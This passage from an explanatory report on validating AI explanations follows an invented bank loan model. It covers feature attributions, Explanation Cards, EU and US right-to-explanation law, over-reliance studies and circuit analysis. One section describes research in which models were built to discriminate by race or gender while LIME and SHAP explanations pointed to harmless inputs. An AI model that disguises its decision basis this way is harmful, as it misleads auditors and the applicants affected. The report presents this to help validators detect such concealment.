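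One study tested the consistency of heatmap explanations by varying the radiation dose and rotating the images. The heatmaps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. However, one example used a rotation of 50 degrees, much more than a patient shifting position would cause. The study also tested plausibility by comparing the heatmaps with the true lesion locations, which Ablation CAM matched significantly better than Eigen CAM.

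Ablation CAM also did better on fidelity. When the researchers randomised layers of the model or masked the highlighted regions, Ablation CAM's heatmaps changed and the model's accuracy fell. With Eigen CAM, masking the highlighted regions left accuracy largely intact, which suggests that the model had not relied on them much. The individual examples are less convincing. In the one chosen to illustrate high fidelity, masking the highlighted region greatly changed the heatmap but did not change the prediction. In a deletion test, an unchanged prediction is evidence against the heatmap.

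Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness, which requires a study with medical professionals. A heatmap that does well on the other three criteria could still fail to help anyone. The framework sets no pass marks, so each developer has to choose and justify thresholds for its own application. A hospital should ask whether the vendor chose its thresholds before or after seeing the results.

It would be safer to test an explanation's fidelity before its plausibility, and to treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a warning about the model. The researchers want developers to check plausibility first, then fidelity, and to move on to studies with clinicians only if an explanation passes both. In their own example, a flawed classifier separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of the image. A faithful heatmap would highlight the background and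 do badly on plausibility. A developer who discarded it for that reason would lose the evidence that the model was relying on the background.

The measurements must come from the model in use. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation methods for a bank's fraud detection system and gave SHAP 5 out of 5 for fidelity. That rating came from a synthesis of the research literature, not from a test on the bank's model, yet it carried half the weight in SHAP's score for usefulness to developers. SHAP's results depend heavily on its settings, so such a rating should not be used as evidence for a particular claim.

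### Attributions that hide discrimination

Most of these tests assume that the developer wants to find errors, but a developer may want to hide something. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided the cases of real people purely by race or gender, but whose explanations mostly pointed to a harmless input. This worked on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in different communities and German loan applicants. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. Slack and colleagues conclude that existing explanations of this kind are not enough to establish whether a model discriminates.

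Less deliberate choices can have a similar effect. According to Patel, Hwang and others found that choices such as grouping ages into bands can change SHAP's results, and they warned that someone could exploit this to make a discriminatory model look neutral.

A validator should therefore examine the decisions themselves. The bank's logs contain real applications and outcomes, so the validator can compare refusal rates for men and women with similar incomes, debts and repayment histories. A developer can't alter these rates by changing the explanation, so a large gap is a reason to investigate even if SHAP gives gender a value of zero. The comparison may require personal data that the bank doesn't normally use, and a gap could have a lawful cause.

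The validator should also confirm that the model under test is the one making decisions, for example by rerunning a sample of logged applications and checking that the scores match. Patel recorded a digital fingerprint of the model before computing the explanations and checked it again afterwards, and a bank could easily do the same. If the validator has access to the code, they can look for any step that treats some cases differently from others. They can also retrain the model from the original data and see whether the retrained model behaves the same way. If a vendor refuses that access, the validator has to rely mainly on comparing outcomes.

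### When an explanation carries no information

An honest developer can follow every instruction and still produce an attribution that reveals almost nothing about a complex model. In 2025, Günther and colleagues formally defined when an explanation is "informative". Their definition starts with all the models the bank might have built that give this applicant a score of 30, then keeps only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are less complex as a group than the full set, measured by how well each group can fit random noise.

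By this definition, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, because a tree with enough branches can produce a given set of SHAP values for one applicant and still treat other applicants in almost any way. Gradients and counterfactual explanations have the same problem with smooth functions in general. These explanations become informative when the recipient also knows that the model is simple or changes slowly, for example that the tree is shallow.

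These proofs apply to people who have only the score and the explanation, such as most applicants, or a supervisor who receives only the file. A validator who can run the model can learn much more about it, which is another reason to give validators access. The definition is also strict, since it concerns whether an explanation narrows down the model's general behaviour, while an applicant may care about a single change to their own application.

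One way to test a feature-based explanation is to change an input and see whether the prediction changes as the explanation suggests. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. The SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, so the doctor might expect an older patient to have a higher predicted risk. But when the researchers raised the patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. A change in age can also alter the SHAP values of the other inputs, which a plot for age alone does not show.

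Testers can vary the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and plot the range of changes in the prediction. The doctor can rely on the SHAP plot for patients like these if that range is narrow and follows the SHAP values, but a wide range means the SHAP plot is no guide to the prediction. SHAP recovers each input's effect exactly for a generalised additive model, so it is most reliable for models that people could understand without it.

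The bank can run the same check on the applicants most similar to the one it refused, varying debt and then income. If the scores respond the same way across the group, the bank can make a claim about that group and state its boundaries. This would also let it tell recipients something definite about the explanation's stability. If the scores respond differently among these applicants, the claim should cover only the refused applicant and the changes the validator tried.

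## What should people who receive an explanation be told?

The applicant who scored 30 will probably never see the validator's tests, but will get a letter and may spend months acting on it. European and American law both give people a right to reasons, but neither clearly requires the bank to warn them about an explanation's limits. A letter can therefore comply with the law and still lead someone to do the wrong thing.

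### What EU law gives the applicant

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The bank refuses every application that scores below 50, so its refusals probably count as fully automated unless an officer really reconsiders them.

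The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It claimed that trade secrets excused it from telling her more. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough to comply.

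The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An agency does not meet this duty by giving her a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The duty still applies when the model is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

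The words "actually applied" matter to the bank. If the model gives the applicant 30 whatever their debt, a letter that gives debt as the reason does not describe the principles the model applied. This wording is arguably the nearest thing in EU law to a requirement that explanations be faithful. But the applicant has no easy way to check whether an explanation is faithful. The Austrian court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could verify what the agency told her. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt the expert's list of disclosures. Another part of Article 15 lets the customer check that her personal data are correct, but she may have to rely on a regulator or a court to check the explanation.

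A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, but the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. The bank therefore can't refuse access just by saying that its model is confidential. It should have a full version ready for the authority, and its vendor contracts should let it hand over the vendor's material.

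The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made with human involvement. Under Article 86, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, an affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As the deployer, the bank must give this explanation even if it bought the model.

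Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant refused automatically by the model would rely on the GDPR, while one refused by an officer who had weighed the model's score would rely on Article 86. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the newer right may be overshadowed by the GDPR and have little practical effect. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, treats it in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) as a right that must let people challenge decisions effectively.

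### When Article 86 starts to apply

The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act still appears to start on 2 August 2026, the date given in the *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium. In their 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe also reads the amendment as leaving unchanged any date it does not specifically address (*EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*).

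Even so, Article 86 may help few people before December 2027. Lawmakers postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. It could also cite Article 111's exception for existing systems whose design does not change significantly. Read literally, that exception also exempts the operators of those systems from Article 86.

A court might reject both arguments, because a deployer can tell someone why it refused a loan without the delayed technical standards or the national authorities. The bank would be wise to answer requests now, especially since the GDPR requires much of the same work.

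### What US lenders must tell people they refuse

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that denies the application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It can't give as its only reason that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

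The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a lender whose model ignores debt can't give debt as a reason. It also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant could therefore be told that they were refused because of their income, but not what income would have been enough.

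The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The choice of comparison can change the reasons given in the letter, just as it changed the main reason from debt to income in the two-input SHAP example. A lender should use the same comparison for every applicant.

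The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It said that a lender is not exempt just because its model is hard to explain. It also warned lenders not to pick a reason from the sample form unless it is the specific and accurate one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a compliance department should confirm the current status of each circular before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons would remain without the circulars, because it comes from the statute and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted.

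### How a correct answer can mislead

A counterfactual letter, which tells an applicant what change would have led to approval, is more useful than one that only lists factors such as "income" or "length of residence", but people can read too much into it. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 a year and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. The advice is correct in that the model would approve her with $14,000 and everything else unchanged. She decides to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she will have $14,000 at 34. The advice doesn't cover that case, because her age and income will also have changed.

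Her plan assumes that $15,000 would also be enough, that a higher income can't hurt, and that being two years older won't affect the model's decision. The bank hasn't told her any of this. If a friend with similar finances asks for advice, she may pass on the same tip.

She could be wrong on every point. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, can approve applicants within a small range of values and refuse those on several sides of it. In the researchers' illustration, which uses a random forest to predict people's income, increasing a person's working hours beyond the suggested number turned a favourable prediction back into an unfavourable one. A bank might well avoid such an erratic model, but the applicant would receive the same letter either way, so she can't tell which kind of model the bank used.

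### A card for the loan applicant

Günther and colleagues propose that the bank check these assumptions itself and report the results on an "Explanation Card" alongside the ordinary explanation. This makes the explanation's provider responsible for stating what people can conclude from it. For a counterfactual, the bank checks three properties. In the formulas, f is the model's score, t the cut-off, x₀ the applicant's data and x_C the counterfactual.

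- Monotonicity in an input means that raising that input further never loses the approval. For every approved case x in a set that includes the counterfactual, f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for any λ ≥ 0, where eⱼ changes only input j.
- Stability of the counterfactual means that every input has a lower and an upper limit around the counterfactual, l < x_C < u, and the model approves every case between them: f(x) ≥ t.
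- Stability around the input means that similar limits exist around the applicant, l < x₀ < u. The model refuses everyone between them but would approve them after the same change: f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀).

Their example card comes from a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, a historical dataset with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM). The card advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and build it up to 100 DM. This works as long as the savings are above 100 DM and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credit make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card adds that applicants younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and advice.

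A loan officer who read the odd condition about the checking account might ask why opening an account should count against anybody. An ordinary counterfactual would not have prompted that question. The advice on another of the researchers' cards, for a model that predicts income, is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. That advice holds only if the person's education stops at a master's degree, so a doctorate could invalidate it.

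The researchers could find these limits easily because each branch of a decision tree compares one input with a threshold, so the path to an approval is a list of limits. The bank's neural network has no such list, so the bank would have to try many combinations of inputs near the counterfactual, and could usually claim only that it had found no refusals among those it tried.

### What the loan card proves

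The card has some mathematical support. Günther and colleagues had earlier defined an informative explanation as one that narrows down how the model might behave in general. Using this definition, they prove that, if the model could be any continuous function with values between 0 and 1, a counterfactual needs one of the two kinds of stability to be informative, and either is enough. Monotonicity at the counterfactual alone does not make it informative.

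A bare counterfactual gives the model's answer at a single point, and monotonicity in one input extends this to a line. With continuous data, a randomly chosen applicant has no chance of landing exactly on either, so the model could still treat other people in any way. A region of stability has volume, so other applicants can fall inside it, and the recipient knows what the model would decide for them.

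This standard is easy to meet, though, because some region of stability always exists if the score is continuous and the counterfactual clears the cut-off by any margin. A card that guaranteed approval for balances between $13,999 and $14,001 would count as informative but would be useless to someone saving $5,000 a year. The card therefore has to include the size of the region.

The theorems also assume that the model stays the same. If the applicant takes two years to save and the bank retrains its model every year, the bank will assess her new application with a different model. A lender should therefore say until what date it will honour the advice, or state plainly that its criteria may change. Honouring the advice is fairer to someone who has acted on it, but the bank might then have to lend to people it would refuse under its newer model.

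A card shows limits as well as one successful change, so it adds to the risk that someone could reconstruct the model from its explanations. The bank can reduce this risk by including only inputs the applicant is likely to change, such as savings, income and age.

### A card for the doctor

A SHAP explanation needs a different card. In the heart disease example from Günther and colleagues, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. On a plot of all patients, the values range from roughly −0.3 to −0.1 around that age and rise to about zero at 53. Predicted risk can fall even where SHAP values rise, but the doctor could easily conclude from the plot that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.

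This can happen because the plot shows only the SHAP value for age, while the prediction depends on the SHAP values for all inputs. Suppose that making the patient ten years older raises the SHAP value for age by 0.2 but lowers the one for exercise-induced chest pain (angina) by 0.3. The plot for age shows a rise of 0.2, but the prediction falls by 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the researchers did find that the SHAP values for angina varied from 0.3 to 0.5 among patients who all had it, so other inputs must have affected them.

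The doctor's card begins with the prediction, a score of 0.565, and a note that any positive score means "sick". It then defines the group of similar patients: men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure from 112 to 160 and several other measurements within set limits. A plot for each input shows the group's SHAP values, with dotted lines marking the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the researchers varied that input alone. Widely spaced lines mean the doctor should not rely on the plot. The lines come from 50 patients, so another patient who fits the description could fall outside them.

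The theorems for SHAP are also weaker than they may look. One covers the case where each SHAP value stays within a stated tolerance throughout the group. Because the values add up to the prediction, the prediction can't vary by more than the sum of the tolerances. Günther and colleagues prove that the explanation is informative if this sum is less than either the person's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, or one minus that score. For a loan applicant who scores 0.30, a total tolerance of 0.69 would meet this condition. All the applicant would then know about similar people's scores is that none is above 0.99.

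Another theorem bounds how far the model can be from a generalised additive model within the group. If the model is close to additive, the doctor can read each plot separately. The bound uses the average variance of each SHAP value among people with the same value of that input. If this variance is at most ε for every input, an additive model can reproduce the predictions with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. The loan model has forty inputs, so d² is 1,600 and the guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny. Fitting the additive model and measuring its error directly is more practical, as the paper also suggests.

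### Do the cards help people?

Nobody has yet shown that these cards improve what people understand or do. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. They cite research by VanNostrand and others (2024) in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they covered a region instead of a single point. That is encouraging for the loan card, but it is little evidence for the SHAP card, which is much more technical. Günther and colleagues hope that someone will develop simpler cards.

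They also argue that cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act, which covers instructions for deployers, and help deployers answer requests under Article 86. This legal argument is plausible, but it depends partly on the missing user studies, because an explanation that confuses its reader is unlikely to be "clear and meaningful".

A longer letter could even do harm if applicants skip the conditions or mistake the card for a promise. The bank can test this cheaply before it changes its letters by giving 50 people the plain counterfactual and another 50 the card, then asking both groups whether $15,000 would also be enough and whether being two years older could matter. If the people given the card do no better, the bank should rewrite the card.

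### Recording what the bank sent and what happened next

The GDPR generally gives someone refused by a fully automated decision the right to have a person intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use these rights effectively. The bank therefore needs to keep the explanation together with a record of whatever the applicant did in response.

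In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer credit application, the information they used and the notice for 25 months. It doesn't require them to keep the model version or the explanation method. The following record is a recommendation and continues the invented case of the debt claim.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Explanation sent | Letter of 12 January, saved word for word; main reason given: debt |
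| Model and inputs | Consumer loan network, version 4.2; logged application; score 30 |
| Explanation method | SHAP, with the settings file used that day |
| Conditions and expiry stated | None |
| Contest | On 3 February, the applicant wrote that they had paid off the debt in December, and asked for a person to review the refusal |
| Review | An officer not involved in the refusal corrected the debt to zero and reran version 4.2; score still 30 |
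| Outcome for the decision | Refusal upheld |
| Outcome for the explanation | Debt withdrawn as the reason; new letter sent on 27 February, after the validator confirmed that an income one quarter higher would have given a score of 50 |
| Follow-up | Owner to find and correct other letters that gave debt as the reason |

The record needs separate entries for the decision and the explanation because either can be wrong when the other is right. If the bank recorded only "refusal upheld", nobody would notice that it had given the applicant a false reason. The officer also had to use version 4.2, because a different score from a newer model would not show whether the original letter was right.

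The applicant complained about a mistake in their data, but the review exposed a mistake in the explanation that probably affected other people too. The owner should therefore search for similar letters as soon as one turns out to be wrong.

The number of contests is a poor measure of how many letters are wrong, because someone who believes a false reason sees no cause to complain. Each month, the owner could randomly pick a hundred letters that advise a change and rerun the original model on each applicant's data with that change made. The committee would then know how many of those applicants the model would have approved.

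## Do explanations improve the decisions of the people who use them?

Suppose the bank corrects its explanation, and the screen now accurately shows loan officers that income lowered a score. Officers review every application within five points of the cut-off. One applicant scores 47 because she is on parental leave at half pay, though she returns to her full salary next month. The officer sees "low income", finds it reasonable and confirms the refusal. Although the explanation is faithful, it has made a bad decision easier to accept.

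*AI Knows Best?* (2025) defines *over-reliance* as following a wrong suggestion and making a wrong decision as a result. Under-reliance means ignoring a correct suggestion and deciding wrongly. The committee needs evidence on both because the bank counts on its officers to catch the model's mistakes, and no test of faithfulness involves an officer. The AI Act's oversight rules also mention over-reliance, but people who know about the problem can still over-rely on a model.

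In a trial by Jabbour and others (2023), a biased model made clinicians less accurate even when explanations exposed its fault. The 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations marked on the X-rays. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. That difference of about two points was not statistically significant, though the trial could not rule out a benefit of up to seven points. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

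### What the early experiments found

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. All groups saw the same predictions, but the model had either two inputs or eight, and only some participants saw its formula.

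People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box. Seeing a formula made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. Both formulas added $350,000 for every bathroom, which badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see that figure stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not.

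Too much information was probably the cause. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those shown its formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A bank could flag unusual applications and ask loan officers for their own view first. But the participants were laypeople earning a flat fee, and a loan officer may examine an unusual case more carefully.

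Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in the studies that seemed to favour explanations. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and about 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. But the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its answers.

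Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 participants. In one task, participants judged whether a beer review was positive or negative. They got 82% right alone, and the AI got 84%. Participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, while those who also saw the most influential words highlighted got 88%. Adding explanations also brought no significant gain on book reviews or on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

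These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The AI made most of its mistakes there on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to be suspicious of it.

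### Feeling informed, trusting the model and deciding well

A vendor might report that nine out of ten loan officers found its explanations helpful. That would show that the officers feel informed, but not that they trust the model more or make better decisions.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The user feels informed | Ratings of usefulness, satisfaction or understanding | Whether the user has understood the model correctly |
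| The user trusts the model | Stated confidence in the model, or how far the user moves towards its answer | Whether the model deserved that trust in this case |
| The user decides better | Share of correct decisions, counted separately for right and wrong outputs | Whether people behave the same way in their daily work |

For the second outcome, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a measure called weight of advice:

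weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction, m is the prediction, and u₂ is the person's final estimate. If an officer scores an applicant 60, sees the model's score of 30 and settles on 45, the officer has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Counting how often officers agree with the model would include those who already agreed before they saw its score. To test understanding, researchers can ask people to predict the model's output, which is a harder test than asking whether they understand the model.

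The three outcomes often diverge. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than those who saw the eight-input black box (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but they did not follow it more closely. On the LSAT questions, 63% of participants who saw expert-written explanations found the AI useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also points out that researchers often evaluate explanations by trust, confidence and perceived understanding, which do not always predict how well people decide.

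### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give supporting details with an answer, even when no one asks for them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's answers, some of which were wrong. They varied whether each answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

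Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was correct or wrong. They also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. Sources raised acceptance of correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced acceptance of wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, although only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. A bank that uses a language model to summarise applications would probably do better to link each claim to the payslip behind it than to lengthen the summary.

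Results were more favourable in a radiology study. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning to a single diagnosis. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given little or no explanation.

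Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures give this little support. Radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. When they saw a single diagnosis with only a short accompanying text, the rate was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the text was correct. The rate was much higher with a list of possible diagnoses, at 63.3% or 80.0%, although doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. These rates are based on between four and seven wrong diagnoses per format.

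GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, against 75% when it gave only a diagnosis), so part of the gain may come from better advice. The benefit remained after one statistical adjustment for this. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though they note that this excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

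### What the pooled studies show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. People who had an AI's answer and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The explanation added only 0.09 standard deviations compared with the AI's answer alone. If the standard deviation of accuracy is ten percentage points, that is less than one more correct decision in a hundred.

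Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. It did not differ significantly between feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result from an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. They read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not significant.

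*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses 74 studies to compare the performance of people working with AI with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. When participants saw explanations but were never told the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they saw explanations and were also told the right answer after each case, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the margin of error included zero.

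The idea is plausible, since people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out when the AI was wrong. But none of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and not to others, so the difference could have another cause. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and their participants outperformed the AI, but did just as well without explanations. Loan officers, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and they never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

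### Who benefits, and on which tasks

Explanations seem to help most when people can check them against something, such as a source, an easy case or their own expertise. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who first received an explanation of an AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and so at choosing which tasks to hand over to the AI. A bank could use a global explanation this way when training officers, without putting a local one on every screen. But explanations do not always help experts. They did not help the clinicians in the Jabbour trial, who could surely have told that bone density does not cause pneumonia.

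Some favourable results come from studies that tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one example, and the researchers acknowledge this limitation. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the AI raises their accuracy.

### A test the bank could run before approval

None of these studies can show how the bank's own officers will react to its screen. Lago and colleagues suggest testing what they call usefulness by having users do the same task with and without the explanation. The design below is a recommendation that applies this idea to the loan model, and its results are invented.

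The validator picks 30 closed applications with all their documents, so the test cannot harm a real applicant. The model's output is right for 20 and wrong for 10. Senior underwriters settle the correct decision for each case in advance. Repayment records would be a poor standard for correctness, because a sensible loan can still default.

Some of the wrong outputs should be mistakes the model has made, like the one about parental leave. The validator can create others by entering a false income and letting the software produce the score and explanation as usual. An officer who reads the payslip can find the error. The validator should not write explanations by hand, because these could be more or less convincing than the real ones.

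Forty officers take part. The bank randomly assigns half to see only the score and half to see the score with its explanation. All 40 review the 30 applications in random order. They know that the model makes mistakes but not how many the test contains. Working conditions should match the real job, including the time allowed and any feedback. If officers won't normally record their own view before seeing the score, they shouldn't do so in the test, because that step alone may help them catch errors. *WebXAII* (2025) describes open-source software for running experiments of this kind.

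| Result | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, out of 400 | 372 | 388 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 28 | 12 |
| Errors corrected, out of 200 | 90 | 70 |
| Errors accepted | 110 | 130 |
| Correct decisions, out of 600 | 462 | 458 |
| Officers who found the screen useful, out of 20 | 10 | 15 |

The officers preferred the screen with explanations, and total accuracy was almost the same with or without them. But the officers who saw explanations accepted 20 more errors, which is a problem if the bank employs them to catch errors.

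Total accuracy also depends on how many errors the validator planted. If the model in use is wrong on one application in twenty, rather than one in three, the same officers would be right about 94% of the time with explanations and 91% without. An officer who accepted every output without reading it would be right 95% of the time, so total accuracy is a poor measure of how well officers review. The committee should decide how many accepted errors it will tolerate before the test, because afterwards supporters of the explanation could cite the 94% and opponents could cite the 130.

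With 20 officers in each group, the gap in corrected errors could be due to chance, particularly if a few careless officers landed in the same group. The bank should treat the gap as a warning and test more officers. Finding no gap in a small test would also not show that the explanation is harmless.

For every decision, the bank should record the model version, the output and explanation shown, whether the output was right, what the officer decided and why, and how long the decision took. The officer's reasons are especially useful when the officer accepted a wrong output. If most of these errors involve an income figure that officers didn't compare with the payslip, the bank can show the payslip next to the figure and repeat the test with new cases.

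## Would a second analyst reach the same explanation of a model's inner workings?

The bank also uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and pass their income to the scoring network. Suppose the language model sometimes mistakes a weekly wage for a monthly one, and the vendor sends the bank a diagram of the circuit that supposedly reads the pay period. Nobody at the bank can judge the diagram by looking at it. The validator could ask a second analyst to study the same model with the same software, without seeing the first analyst's work. Research on circuits suggests that the second diagram might look very different, because analysts have to make many choices that the software doesn't make for them.

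### How analysts find a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and an MLP block, which transforms the information held at each word. Later components use the results of earlier ones. A circuit consists of a few of these components and the connections between them.

The usual way to find a circuit is activation patching. An activation is the set of numbers that a component outputs for a given text. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe three runs of the model, which form steps 2 to 4 of this procedure:

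1. The analyst chooses a behaviour. Here, the model answers "monthly" or "weekly" to a question about the pay period.
2. The analyst runs the model on a normal prompt, a payslip marked "monthly", and saves every activation.
3. The analyst runs the model on an altered prompt, the same payslip marked "weekly".
4. The analyst repeats the altered run, but replaces one component's activation with the one saved in step 2.
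5. The analyst measures how far the answer moves back towards "monthly".
6. The analyst repeats steps 4 and 5 for the other components and keeps those whose effect exceeds a threshold.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give a typical score for step 5. For component k, it is

score(k) = F(altered prompt, with k patched) − F(altered prompt)

where F is the metric. A common metric is the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score for "monthly" minus its raw score for "weekly". Suppose F is 5 on the normal payslip and −3 on the altered one. If patching one attention head raises F from −3 to −1, the head's score is 2, a quarter of the gap of 8. The analyst would keep the head with a threshold of 1 and drop it with a threshold of 3.

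Almost every step involves a choice:

| Step | Choices left to the analyst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Which behaviour to study, with which prompts and how many |
| 3 | How to alter the prompt, for example by changing one word or by putting random words in place of a passage |
| 4 | Whether to patch whole components or single connections, and whether to insert an activation from another prompt, an average or zero |
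| 5 | Which metric to use, such as the logit difference, the probability of one answer or the change in all the model's probabilities |
| 6 | Where to set the threshold, and which automated method to use for the search |

The analyst can also patch in the other direction, putting an activation from the altered run into the normal one. This tests whether the behaviour depends on the component, while the procedure above tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

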